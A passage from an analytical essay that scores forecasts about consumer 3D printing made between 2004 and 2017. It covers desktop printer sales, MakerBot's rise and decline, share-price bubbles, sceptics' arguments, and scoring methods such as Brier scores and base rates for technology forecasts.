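| 2013 | Consumer impact in 2025 | $100 billion to $300 billion | Well under $40 billion |

The fourth row gives two outcomes because the sources define the market differently. Wohlers Associates uses a broad definition and gets $24.2 billion. AM Research gets $16 billion by adding up individual companies' core 3D printing revenue, as *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again* explains. The same article mentions a third estimate, about €11.3 billion, which covers only industrial printing. Vicari's forecast was too low by either of the first two estimates, though perhaps only by a quarter.

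The forecast in the fifth row, also from Gartner's October 2014 release, was less accurate than the unit forecasts. Sales and servicing of printers made up 26% of the $24.2 billion in 2025, or about $6.3 billion. Seven years after the target date, buyers were spending less than half of what Gartner had expected but buying more than twice as many machines.

The revenue forecasts of 2013 held up better largely because their assumptions were more modest. To rise from $2.2 billion in 2012 to $10.8 billion in 2021, revenue had to grow about 19% a year, less than the industry's average of 25.4% over the previous 25 years. Gartner expected consumer printer sales to keep growing at a rate they had sustained for a much shorter time. Industrial printing also had customers who already knew what they wanted to print.

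### The second wave

The companies that led the boom made few of the desktop printers that eventually sold in the millions. In 2016 the largest sellers of cheap machines were XYZprinting of Taiwan and the American brand Monoprice, with average prices below $500, according to IT-Online. By 2025 Chinese firms made over 90% of the world's entry-level printers, and Bambu Lab alone had 37% of the market, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026).

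Creality led the first part of this wave with low prices. Its Ender-3, which went on sale in 2018, made basic printing affordable for many more hobbyists. The average price of a desktop printer was $1,052 in 2016 and, according to *行業概覽*, about $350 in 2020.

Then prices rose as buyers paid more for printers that were easier to use. The average price reached $500 in 2024, and CIC expects it to reach $650 by 2029. Bambu Lab shipped 1.2 million printers in 2024 and Creality shipped about 700,000, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Valuing the Creality IPO*.

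Basiliere predicted this change quite well in 2014. He wrote that mainstream buyers would demand simple "plug and print" machines, and that enthusiasts would "rage at the perversion" of open-source ideals. His timing was wrong, since he expected such machines to drive growth from 2015, but he predicted better than Bowyer that most people would choose convenience over a design they could copy.

Cheap desktop printers have so far done more to displace expensive 3D printers than to displace factories. CONTEXT found that shipments of machines costing $2,500 to $20,000 fell 15% in 2025, mainly because buyers of extrusion printers had moved to cheaper models. According to Wohlers Associates' *Impact of low-cost 3D printers on the additive manufacturing market* (2025), revenue from selling and servicing printers fell 1.5% in 2024, although makers shipped about four million desktop machines that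 year.

Adoption in rich countries is probably well above the world average. China exported about 1.95 million printers to the United States in 2025, according to *Asia AM Watch*, or about one for every 67 of the roughly 130 million American households. Some went to schools, businesses and print farms, but a few more years at this rate could make printers fairly common in American homes.

Investors were enthusiastic again by 2026. Creality, which had made a small loss in 2025, offered 73.4 million shares at HK$18.80 each, worth about HK$1.4 billion in total, and expected trading to start in Hong Kong on 29 May (Creality, 2026). Investors applied for 3,829 times the number of shares set aside for the Hong Kong public, according to *Creality’s Listing*. Those shares were initially only a tenth of the offering, but international investors also asked for nearly 27 times what was available to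 them.

The new forecasts are ambitious too, though the first result was better than expected. In the March 2026 prospectus, CIC estimated that people would spend $4.9 billion on consumer 3D printing in 2025, including plastic, accessories and software. By May, Creality (2026) was citing a CIC figure of $6.0 billion for 2025 and a forecast of $27.2 billion for 2030, which would require growth of about 35% a year for five years. Creality had paid for the prospectus research.

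3D Printing Industry forecast in 2018 that 50 million to 100 million desktop printers would be sold in 2030. It expected sales of 1 million to 1.5 million in 2020, which proved too low, and assumed growth of 42% to 50% a year from then on. Starting from China's 5.03 million exports in 2025, sales would have to grow by 58% a year to reach even 50 million in 2030. If they grew by 32% a year, the rate of the past eight years, they would reach about 20 million.

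## Promoters, investors and sceptics

Creality paid for the research in its share prospectus, so readers had an obvious reason to be careful with the forecasts. The interests behind forecasts were harder to see in the first boom. Engineers, companies, journalists, analysts, politicians and investors all benefited from repeating the most exciting account of 3D printing, and few had anything to gain by estimating how likely it was to come true.

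### How expectations grew

In 2006 a RepRap prototype could slowly make small plastic parts, and Bowyer told an audience that year that the machine probably wouldn't become widely used. But he needed volunteers to improve it, and people are more willing to volunteer for a project that might make everyone rich than for one that offers a cheaper way to make small parts.

Companies then had to sell printers to people who weren't engineers, and the name "3D printing" helped. *Sociotechnical Visions of 3D Printing* (Schneider, Roßmann and Lösch, 2020) points out that "additive manufacturing" brings a factory to mind, while "3D printing" suggests a device next to the home computer. MakerBot went further and presented 3D printing as the foundation of the next industrial revolution, according to VentureBeat's *3D printing is a gimmick says Foxconn prez and he's sorta right*.

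In April 2012 The Economist's cover showed someone drinking coffee at a desk in a living room while an assembly line turned out hammers, cars and planes. Schneider and colleagues see some irony in this, because a year earlier the magazine had called the home printing of downloaded products a faraway dream. Magazines needed cover pictures, and a picture has no room for that kind of qualification.

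Analysts sold reports and advice to companies that were deciding whether to invest, and they borrowed each other's numbers. In January 2015 the consultancy Deloitte predicted in *3D printing is a revolution* that nearly 220,000 printers would be sold that year, "in line with the industry consensus". The footnote to this sentence cites only a Gartner press release. Anyone who read both firms' forecasts would have thought they had reached similar figures independently, when Deloitte had relied on Gartner.

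After the 2008 financial crisis, politicians wanted good news about manufacturing. In his 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama said that 3D printing "has the potential to revolutionize" the way people make things. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Lies Ahead for 3-D Printing?* reported the claim and also referred to "breathless news stories". Obama repeated the claim in 2014, and had himself scanned and printed as a bust. He was talking about American industry, but people who had seen the Economist's cover could easily take his words as support for manufacturing at home.

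Hardly anyone in this sequence had to lie. A president who says "has the potential" promises nothing, and Bowyer had stated his doubts openly. The doubts got lost as one group repeated what it had heard from another. The publicity misled even professionals. TCT Magazine's *3D printer overhype* describes designers and engineers who had believed it until they talked to an expert.

### Whether promises bring in what they need

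Sociologists have studied this process in other technologies. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises matter most before a product has proved its worth, because it needs continued investment until then. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, defined expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". On this view, shared expectations help to produce a technology by attracting money and people and guiding their work.

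In *The Future as Practice*, Alvial-Palavicino (2015) applies these ideas to 3D printing and graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. She describes a cycle in which engineers treat a widely believed promise as a requirement, then make further promises based on their work. Her extreme example is Moore's law, the expectation that computing power will keep rising while its cost falls. It came true for decades partly because an association of chip companies and researchers planned around it every year.

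She finds that open-source developers in 3D printing treated the future as something to experiment with, while businesses treated it as a race. Promises brought resources to both groups. RepRap's volunteers found better plastics, and Live Science's *Vaporware hype hurts 3D printing marketplace* credits the publicity with increasing competition and encouraging entrepreneurs to start companies.

But Moore's law worked because chip makers depended on each other and could coordinate their plans. No association could do the same for millions of households, and a family that doesn't need a printer won't buy one just to help the industry meet its forecasts. Alvial-Palavicino accepts that most expectations don't come true and that researchers can trace their effects only in hindsight. That makes the theory hard to test. It explains well why people invested early, but it is little help in predicting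 whether the product will sell.

The COVID-19 pandemic came closer to testing the promise of local production. *Sociotechnical Visions of 3D Printing* (Roßmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the 2020 study, describes how volunteers in and around Karlsruhe printed and assembled more than 5,000 face shields within a couple of weeks, when industry and global trade could not deliver them. Years of talk about local production had left the volunteers with printers, contacts and a clear idea of what to do, which made them a useful reserve in an emergency, although the shields turned out to give no effective protection against the virus. The volunteers did not become a rival to the factories, and the researchers saw no long-term benefit once the usual supply chains recovered.

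### MakerBot

Bre Pettis, Adam Mayer and Zach Smith founded MakerBot in New York in January 2009. Smith had helped to start a foundation that supported RepRap, and Bowyer and his wife Christine provided $25,000 of the first $75,000 in funding. The company began shipping kits in April. Demand was so high that MakerBot offered to pay owners to print parts for new machines, so for a while some customers' printers helped to make more printers.

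By March 2011 MakerBot had sold about 3,500 kits. The venture capital firm Foundry Group invested $10 million in the company that August. Smith left in April 2012, partly because of a disagreement over open-source principles, and in September the company announced that it would not publish the physical design of its new printer, the Replicator 2. In Alvial-Palavicino's terms, MakerBot had moved from the "experiment" to the "race".

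In June 2013 Stratasys bought MakerBot in a share deal worth $604 million, of which it paid $403 million up front. MakerBot had sold 22,000 printers by then, so the upfront payment came to about $18,000 per printer sold. One of its earlier models had cost $1,100. Stratasys was therefore paying almost entirely for future growth. At an illustrative profit of $500 per printer, MakerBot would have had to sell about 800,000 more to earn back the upfront payment.

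MakerBot sold about 78,000 more printers in the next three years. In January 2014 it introduced a new generation of printers with a "smart extruder", a print head that owners could swap. The part often failed after a short time and cost a lot to replace. A class action lawsuit followed, but a court dismissed it. MakerBot eventually brought out a better extruder. In April 2015 the company laid off about 100 of its 500 employees and closed its three shops. It laid off another 80 people in October.

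MakerBot announced its 100,000th sale in April 2016. That year it also closed its production line in New York and moved the work to a contract manufacturer. In February 2017 it cut more than 30% of its staff and turned from consumers to professionals and schools. In August 2022 it merged with Ultimaker, a long-standing competitor, and Stratasys kept a minority stake in the combined company.

MakerBot's decline is good evidence that investors paid too much for the company, but much weaker evidence about how many people would eventually buy a printer from another one. Weak demand was surely part of the problem, since no plausible number of hobbyists in 2013 could have justified the price. However, the company also sold an unreliable part, annoyed the open-source developers who had improved its early machines, and faced rivals selling printers for under $500. Sales of desktop printers as a whole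 were still rising when MakerBot closed its shops.

### The rise and fall of the shares

Stratasys paid for MakerBot with its own shares, which investors had bid up because they expected 3D printing to grow. Roßmann and colleagues tracked the share prices of the main 3D printing companies from 2011 to October 2021. Shares in Stratasys and 3D Systems both peaked around 2014, then fell to about a tenth of their highest value, roughly their level before the boom. 3D Systems closed its line of home printers in 2015.

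The shares jumped again in January 2021 and fell back almost as fast. Over the 52 weeks to 11 November 2021, 3D Systems traded between $4.60 and $56.50, and Stratasys between $11.89 and $56.95. 3D printing itself did not change on that scale, and Roßmann and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to the craze for "meme stocks", shares that small investors were promoting to each other on social media. By November the stock market valued 3D Systems at $3.8 billion and Stratasys at $1.52 billion.

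News coverage followed a similar curve on MarketWatch, a financial news site, where articles about 3D printing peaked at 68 in one quarter of 2014. The researchers don't say whether the articles moved the share prices or the prices prompted the articles, and probably both happened. In German national newspapers, however, coverage rose sharply in 2013 and 2014 and then stayed near that level. Sales of desktop printers, as counted by Wohlers Associates, rose every year from 2014 to 2017, while the shares lost most of their value.

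Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations for a technology peak, collapse and then recover, describes investors' expectations for consumer 3D printing fairly well. But it would have misled anyone who used it to estimate how many printers people were buying.

*Please Make It Stop* (2016), an article in the trade publication Fabbaloo, complained that dismissive articles were unfair to listed companies because they could lower their share prices. If press coverage did affect share prices, the enthusiastic articles of 2013 had presumably raised them.

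### The sceptics' reasons

Some people doubted the boom well before its peak. The journalist Christopher Mims published *Why 3-D Printing Will Go the Way of Virtual Reality* (January 2012) on MIT Technology Review's blog. He thought that people who work with computers tend to forget how difficult physical materials are. He argued that extruding plastic is nothing like firing ceramics, smelting metal or making glass, and that nobody would want plastic versions of everything made from those materials. He added that people still use wood, paper and bamboo for good reasons. Mims called the hope that printing would replace manufacturing "an ideology", and bet that printing would have its biggest effects inside traditional factories.

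Mims was right about materials, and his point still holds for home machines in 2026. The comparison with virtual reality in his title has held up less well. Roßmann and colleagues found that MarketWatch's coverage of virtual reality peaked in 2016, four years after Mims used it as his example of a failed promise.

Two replies to Mims came within days. The writer Tim Maly reminded him that paper printers had also started out crude and were now cheap and common, according to The Dish's *Life With 3D Printers* (2012). Fabbaloo's *3D Printing To Disappear?* (2012) agreed that the materials were too limited for general use but rejected the comparison with virtual reality. Both were reasonable defences of adoption, but neither addressed Mims's main argument, which was about displacement.

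In *Why the 3D printing revolution won't happen in your garage*, Whitwam (2012) expected 3D printing to revolutionise industrial manufacturing, but not production at home. Industry has changed less than he expected, though he was right that the most valuable uses would be industrial.

MIT Technology Review's *The Difference Between Makers and Manufacturers* (2013) made a more detailed case against Anderson's *Makers*. The reviewer asked how sharing design files could change the fact that iPhones and jet planes need the skills and budgets of large manufacturers. Anderson had pointed to couture and fine wine as signs that people would pay for niche products, but those are small markets, and he hadn't tried to estimate the effect on the economy. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School explained that design and production are hard to separate because a designer has to know "what a production process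 can and can't do".

MakerBot's print head soon illustrated Shih's point, since its clever design was not enough to make it last. The printer market later did the same, as Chinese manufacturers came to dominate sales rather than networks of people sharing files. Shih did see value in the makers' ideas about collaboration, but thought makers would have to work with large firms to make progress.

Blum reports in *'3D printing is a gimmick,' says Foxconn boss* that in June 2013 Terry Gou, the head of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, called 3D printing "a gimmick" and offered to write his surname backwards if it was really that good. Gou argued that it didn't suit mass production and that a printed phone wouldn't work, because printers could not assemble electronic components. Both reasons were sound. But he also said that the technology had no real commercial value, although almost the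 whole hearing-aid industry had already adopted it. Foxconn made its money from mass assembly, so Gou had a commercial reason to dismiss printing, just as MakerBot had one to praise it.

VentureBeat supported him with a different argument, that even the most advanced printers took hours to make simple objects. This turned out to be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a print farm can run thousands of printers at once if each one is cheap enough.

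Terry Wohlers doubted that many consumers were buying the "consumer" models. He had better evidence than most, because his firm counted the printers. The firm sold its annual report mainly to industry, so he had little to lose by being frank about the home market.

The economist Robert Gordon doubted that recent inventions would raise productivity as much as electricity and the car had. He expected 3D printing to speed up design and prototyping but to do little for mass production. The industry's small size supports his view. If 3D printing accounts for about 0.14% of manufacturing, doubling the productivity of everyone who uses it would raise manufacturing output by only about 0.14%.

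Deloitte predicted in January 2015 that there would be no "factory in every home", and it gave the fullest list of reasons. Home printers were slow and hard to calibrate, and a printing bed one or two degrees too cold could ruin an object. Plastic cost $50 a kilogram or more. The software was hard to learn, and many owners gave up after a few prints. Above all, most home machines could print only one or two weak plastics, and few useful products are made entirely of weak plastic. Even carmakers, which had used 3D printers since 1988, weren't printing any final parts for production vehicles in North America.

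Some of these problems were temporary, as Deloitte expected. Plastic became cheaper, and printers began to calibrate themselves after 2022. But the limits on materials remained, and ordinary goods stayed cheap in the shops, a factor Deloitte hardly discussed. Sceptics' arguments about materials, assembly and cost held up best, while complaints about awkward machines no longer applied once better ones were built.

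Deloitte also suggested that by 2020 a home printer would be like a power drill, which people own but rarely use, and that 10% to 20% of homes "may have one, or want to have one". The drill was a good comparison for how often most owners would print. The range was too high as a forecast of ownership, since fewer than 2% of homes in China, the United States and Europe had a printer even in 2024, which shows that even well-informed sceptics could overestimate adoption. But the phrase "want to have one" makes the forecast almost impossible to refute.

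### Declaring the market dead

Mims had expected a backlash. He wrote in the same post that it would be a shame if disappointment with 3D printing went too far, and by 2016 it had. The *Please Make It Stop* article that July replied to someone who had written off 3D printers altogether. Fabbaloo conceded that only a limited group of people could use them well, that some smaller companies were struggling to find new markets, and that most companies now spent less time telling the public that everyone should own one. Yet sales of desktop printers grew by almost half that year.

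Other sceptics made narrower claims. *Getting past the hype about 3-D printing* (2017), an MIT Sloan Management Review article drawing on 80 interviews and several factory visits, called near-term expectations for additive manufacturing overblown. That left room for slow growth, which industrial printing then had.

In January 2020, Oliver Smith pronounced consumer 3D printing dead. Manufacturers shipped about 2.8 million printers that year, several times as many as at the height of the excitement. His mistake was partly understandable, because the latest annual counts then available showed growth slowing sharply in 2018, and he couldn't have known that a pandemic would soon keep people at home with time for a hobby. But sales were still growing, and even at 2017's growth rate of 27%, they would double in about three years.

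Smith had followed consumer 3D printing through CES, and when the well-known companies stopped showing home printers there, the consumer market seemed to have disappeared too. Creality's inexpensive Ender-3 had already been on sale for over a year. Share prices didn't reflect Creality's sales either, because the company didn't offer its shares to the public until 2026. An investor watching Stratasys and 3D Systems could see how two American-listed companies had fared, but not how many people in other countries were buying printers from unlisted firms.

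The retrospectives were right that home printers had not replaced factories, but wrongly concluded from this that people would stop buying printers. Promoters had made the reverse error, expecting printers to replace factories because people would buy them.

Researchers who measured attention avoided most of this trouble. In March 2020 Schneider and colleagues wrote, in a paper subtitled "After the First Hype?", that public interest had declined since a peak in 2013 and 2014. In November 2021 Roßmann and colleagues reported no sign in share prices that investors expected the old promises to come true soon. Share prices left out companies that were not listed, including Bambu Lab, which launched the X1 six months later.

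## Scoring the forecasts as a set

Judging the 3D printing forecasters fairly means applying the same rules to many forecasts, because anyone can find a single example to argue that the forecasts were silly, or that they were right but early. Gartner's forecast of sales in 2015 was almost exact, while Gershenfeld's personal fabricator still does not exist.

### Rules for vague forecasts

Researchers who score old forecasts usually find them too vague. In 2012 Carie Mullins, who was studying past technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, warned against forecasts with no date, metric or testable event, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, measures how much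 interpretation forecasts need before anyone can score them.

The scoring in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) required a lot of interpretation. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They discarded statements as vague as "growing role of information" and changed claims that a technology might be available to claims that it would be. Ten senior army scientists then judged the forecasts independently, with at least four judging each one, and could give partial credit. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view but gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

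Using several raters helps only if they agree more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa measures this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each call three-quarters of the forecasts wrong would agree on 62.5% of them by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.625)/0.375, or about 0.47. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), raters who judged how well forecasters had explained their predictions reached a κ of only 0.24. They also rated longer explanations higher, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Raters may likewise judge Bowyer's long, clever page more leniently than a press release.

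Undated claims are harder to score. When Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov and two other science fiction writers, it gave each undated prediction the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones, as Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. That method won't work for someone like Bowyer, who set no deadlines to average.

The table below uses these rules:

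- A forecast is a statement from 2004 to 2017 about adoption, displacement or abundance that is specific enough to turn out false. IDA (2010), a US research institute, published a paper saying that personal manufacturing would "profoundly impact" how people make and consume products. That fits almost any outcome, so it doesn't count.
- "May" and "could" count only if the forecaster calculated a figure, as McKinsey did. International Business Times' *The 3-D Printing Revolution is Here* suggests that there could be a printer in every home by 2040, but adds that a lot could speed this up or slow it down. It doesn't count either.
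- A hit came true by its due date. A late hit came true after that, but by the end of 2026. A miss is past its due date and has not come true.
- An undated claim that has not come true is "unmet", because its author never said when it would. A claim that is not yet due is "open".

### Eighteen forecasts

Three of the forecasts are new to this section. In 2014 the research firm Strategy Analytics expected more than half of American and European homes to have a printer by the late 2020s, according to *Over 50% of All Homes to Have 3D Printers By 2030*. A blog post, *The Next Decade* (2014), predicted that at least a quarter of North Americans would have a printer at home by 2025. Most of the 816 technology executives and experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) expected 5% of consumer products to be 3D printed by 2025.

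| Who | Year | Claim | Due | Strength | Outcome by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer | 2004 | People print goods, no need for shops | None | Displacement | Factories make nearly everything | Unmet |
| Gershenfeld | 2005 | Personal fabricator in every home | 2025 | Adoption | No such machine | Miss |
| Bowyer, via Power | 2008 | "Unlimited wealth" | None | Abundance | Goods far from free | Unmet |
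| Reichental | 2009 | As common as paper printing | None | Adoption | Under 2% of homes in main markets | Unmet |
| News outlets, via Smith | 2010s | As common as microwaves | End of 2010s | Adoption | Under 2% of homes | Miss |
| Hopkinson | 2011 | Competes with moulding for tens of thousands of pieces or more | 2016 | Displacement | Perhaps for a few parts | Unclear |
| McKinsey | 2013 | Consumers gain $100 billion to $300 billion a year | 2025 | Displacement | Well under $40 billion | Miss |
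| Gartner | 2014 | 217,350 printers shipped | 2015 | Adoption | 219,168 | Hit |
| Gartner | 2014 | 2.3 million shipped | 2018 | Adoption | Reached in 2019 or 2020 | Late hit |
| Gartner | 2014 | Mainstream with consumers | 2024 | Adoption | Under 2% of homes | Miss |
| Strategy Analytics | 2014 | Half of US and European homes | Late 2020s | Adoption | Far behind | Open |
| *The Next Decade* | 2014 | A quarter of North American homes | 2025 | Adoption | Far fewer | Miss |
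| Rifkin | 2014 | Many goods at near-zero marginal cost | About 2050 | Abundance | Not so far | Open |
| CONTEXT | 2015 | Over a million sold a year | 2019 | Adoption | Probably reached on time | Hit |
| Gartner | 2015 | 5.6 million shipped | 2019 | Adoption | Reached in 2025 or 2026 | Late hit |
| World Economic Forum survey | 2015 | 5% of consumer products | 2025 | Displacement | About 0.1% of all manufacturing | Miss |
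| Gartner | 2016 | 6.7 million shipped | 2020 | Adoption | Probably reached in 2026 | Late hit |
| ING | 2017 | Half of manufacturing | 2040 to 2060 | Displacement | About 0.1% | Open |

Of the eleven adoption forecasts, two were hits and three were late hits, and all five were about how many printers would be sold. The forecasts about how many homes would have one have all failed or are far behind. Annual sales in the millions can still leave most homes without a printer. At 2.3 million a year, it would take about 870 years to sell one to each of the world's two billion households. Putting a printer in a quarter of US homes would take more than 32 million printers, and CIC's estimate for the whole world in 2024 was 15.8 million.

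None of the five displacement forecasts has clearly come true. Hopkinson's is hard to judge because the break-even quantity varies so much from part to part, and he may have been right about a few small parts.

Neither abundance forecast counts as a miss, but only because Bowyer set no date and Rifkin's date is about 2050. The forecasters who promised the most also made the claims that are hardest to check, so the verdicts make them look better than the evidence justifies. Two forecasts are also too few to support a success rate for abundance claims.

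### How far out and how late

One measure of error in a numerical forecast is the ratio of the forecast to the outcome in the year it was due. Another is the delay, the number of years from then until the forecast level was reached.

Gartner's forecast for 2018 missed by a larger ratio than its forecast for 2020, but was closer on timing. The 2018 forecast of 2.3 million printers was between 3.4 and 4.3 times the actual number and only one or two years too early. The 2020 forecast of 6.7 million was 2.4 times the actual number and probably six years too early.

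If sales grow at a steady rate g, the two measures are linked:

delay = ln(ratio) / ln(1 + g)

Chinese exports have grown by an average of 32% a year since 2017. At that rate, a ratio of 2.4 means a delay of about three years, and ratios of 3.4 and 4.3 mean delays of 4.4 and 5.3 years. The actual delays were different because growth was uneven. The ratio is the safer measure of Gartner's error because one good or bad year can change the delay a lot, but the delay matters more to someone deciding when to build a factory.

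Fye and colleagues instead counted a forecast as successful if the event missed its due date by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon, as Kott and Perconti explain. Gartner's forecast for 2018 looked four years ahead, so its margin was 1.2 years. It succeeded if sales reached 2.3 million in 2019 and failed if they reached that level in 2020, but the available counts aren't enough to tell which happened.

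### What the record says about confidence

Without stated probabilities, the table can't show how well calibrated the forecasters were. If two forecasts in ten come true, the forecasters may have been badly overconfident, or they may have thought each had a 20% chance without saying so.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone makes ten claims, gives each an 80% chance, and two come true. The two successes score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the eight failures score 0.8² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.52. Giving each claim a 20% chance would have scored 0.16. Giving each a 50% chance, as someone who claimed to know nothing might, would have scored 0.25, less than half the confident forecaster's score.

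When all the claims have the same probability p and a share h of them come true, the score is

(p − h)² + h(1 − h)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.36 for the confident forecaster and zero for the one who said 20%. The second term, 0.16, is the same for both. They could reduce it only by telling the good claims from the bad and giving them different probabilities.

Eleven of the forecasts in the table had a due date that has passed and a clear result. Two of them (18%) came true on time. Well-calibrated forecasters would have had an average confidence of about 18%, but people don't usually write that something "will" happen if they think it has less than a one in five chance. If each forecast had a 60% chance of coming true, independently of the others, the probability of two or fewer hits would have been about 0.6%. But the forecasts were not independent. Several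 failed because most households didn't want a printer, so the probability of such a bad result would have been higher than 0.6%. Overconfidence is still the best explanation, but the table can't show how large it was.

### Experts who gave probabilities

A few people did attach numbers to their expectations. In *Predicting the future of additive manufacturing*, Jiang, Kleer and Piller (2017) ran a Delphi survey, in which researchers question a panel of experts in several rounds. They developed 18 projections for 2030 and collected three numerical estimates for each from 65 experts, 3,510 in total. They based their most probable scenario on the six projections that the experts most agreed were likely.

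The experts gave consumers' use of desktop printers only a 32% chance and 3D-printed organs 27.68%, 3D Printing Industry reported. Some consumers were already using desktop printers in 2017, so the experts must have meant widespread use. Whether the projection proves correct in 2030 will depend on how widespread that use has to be. If the standard is close to half of homes, the projection will almost certainly fail, since CIC expects only 40.4 million printers in use worldwide by 2029. The 32% would then score about 0.10 (0.32²). Strategy Analytics' forecast for roughly the same date would score 1 if treated as a certainty.

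In *The impact of additive manufacturing on supply chains*, Durach, Kurpjuweit and Wagner (2017) also surveyed experts and found that some of the effects discussed in the media were unlikely. Experts who had to give an estimate for each claim seem to have been more careful than headline writers.

In the World Economic Forum survey, 81.1% of respondents expected printing to reach 5% of consumer products by 2025. That figure is a share of people, not a probability. If every respondent had thought the outcome 55% likely, all of them could have chosen 2025 or earlier, and the result would have been 100%. The average expected year also leaves out everyone who answered "never", which makes the dates look earlier. Nobody can score the survey's question about the first 3D-printed car in production without deciding how much of the car has to be printed.

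Traders on a small market, *Which is the earliest year we'll have a non-biological 3D printer*, gave a 28% chance that by 2030 a printer would be able to make and assemble a complete copy of itself from raw materials. That seems far too high, since printers still can't make their own motors or chips. The traders had little reason to correct it, because they were risking only play money and the market stays open until 2151.

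### Whether other rules would change the result

Scoring rules can greatly change a success rate. Kott and Perconti got 76% by averaging their raters' scores, 81% by counting every forecast that was at least half right, and 89% by counting every forecast that had pointed to a promising line of research. By that standard, nearly everything in the table would succeed, including the personal fabricator, which researchers are still working on. In the Arb data, Asimov was right on 44% of his predictions overall but 73% of the purely technological ones, and both figures leave out ambiguous cases.

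| Rule | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only hits on time | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Late hits count half | 3.5 of 11 | 32% |
| Late hits count fully | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Late hits count fully, unmet claims are misses | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Late hits count fully, no Gartner forecasts | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The overall rate therefore ranges from 17% to 45%, depending on the scoring rule. Gartner's forecasts affect it so much because they include all three late hits. But no displacement or abundance forecast counts as a success under any of these rules.

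Under the tolerance that Fye and colleagues used, five of the six forecasts scored as misses would still have time to come true. Gershenfeld looked 20 years ahead, so his forecast would have until 2031, and *The Next Decade* would have until 2028. The extra time is unlikely to make any of them correct.

A later cut-off would help the adoption forecasts most. According to CONTEXT, entry-level shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were up 47% on the year before. If American imports of Chinese printers grow by 32% a year from 1.95 million in 2025, and every new printer goes to a home that doesn't have one, a quarter of American homes would have a printer around 2031, about six years later than *The Next Decade* predicted. In practice it would take longer, because some people will be replacing old printers and print farms will buy many of the new ones. 3D Printing Journal's *Will every home have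 a 3D printer?* predicts that within three to five years a home printer will be like an exercise bike, which not everyone has but nobody finds odd. That seems about right for adoption by 2030.

An earlier cut-off would have had the opposite effect. With a cut-off of January 2020, when Smith declared the consumer market dead, none of Gartner's three late hits would have counted.

Extra time has helped the forecasts of displacement much less. *The Future of 3D Printing in 2030*, 3D Printing Industry's 2025 survey of executives, reports a hope that printing will compete with moulding for batches of more than 100,000 by 2030. Hopkinson had expected much the same by 2016. *World Economic Forum Predicts Mass 3D Printing within 10 Years* reports that the Forum made a new forecast in a later paper, which put mass production of printed industrial parts within the next decade.

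The choice of forecasters affects the results more. Sceptics such as Mims and Deloitte were right that home printers would not replace factories, so a table of sceptics' forecasts would have a good record on displacement. The analysts who forecast industry revenue also did better than the promoters. Adding Wohlers Associates' three revenue forecasts from 2013, all of which the industry reached early, would raise the on-time rate from 2 in 11 to 5 in 14. However, those forecasts were mostly about industrial customers, so they are weak evidence about home printing.

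Even a revenue forecast can be hard to score, because research firms disagree about the size of the industry. Vicari's forecast for 2025 was well below the totals from Wohlers Associates and AM Research. But it was only 4% below the estimate from AMT, a manufacturing trade association, which *Measured Growth Signals a More Mature Industry* reports as $12.5 billion. Deloitte complained in its 2019 predictions that market reports based on proprietary research were "neither reproducible nor falsifiable".

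A table of forecasts also omits developments that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since failing to foresee a technology can do as much harm as expecting one that never arrives. None of the 18 forecasts mentions print farms, although these now buy many of the world's desktop printers and have come closer than households to competing with moulding.

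## How often comparable forecasts have come true

Two of the eleven desktop-printing forecasts with a clear result came true on time. Whether that is a poor record depends on how often technology forecasts usually come true. Researchers have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. The rates vary mostly because the researchers studied forecasts with different time horizons and defined success differently.

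### What the studies counted

Fye and colleagues allowed forecasts a margin of 30% of their time horizon. Even so, Kott and Perconti report that only 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of those looking further. Fye and colleagues left out forecasts of more than 20 years because they were so rare, so the 14% covers horizons of roughly 11 to 20 years.

Eight of the eleven printing forecasts covered ten years or less. If each of the eleven had an independent 38% chance of coming true, two or fewer would come true about 15% of the time. So the printing forecasts may have been no worse than ordinary technology forecasts, especially as they had no leeway on their deadlines.

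Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Gartner's Pete Basiliere fits this pattern, since he was right about "plug and print" machines but expected them too soon.

Fye and colleagues also found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as later, which is surprising if technology forecasters are usually optimistic. But nobody can measure the delay of something that hasn't happened, and leaving out such cases, like the personal fabricator, would make forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

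Kott and Perconti's 76% is much higher, although the forecasts they assessed looked 20 to 30 years ahead. They judged whether a technology was ready, not whether people used it. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or was trying one out in the field. This standard suits weapons because armies often don't buy a new one until they need it. By the same standard, a forecast of home 3D printing would count as entirely true once a home printer was on sale, even if few people bought one.

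The 38 forecasts about sensing, communication and computing had an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-right forecasts count as wrong).

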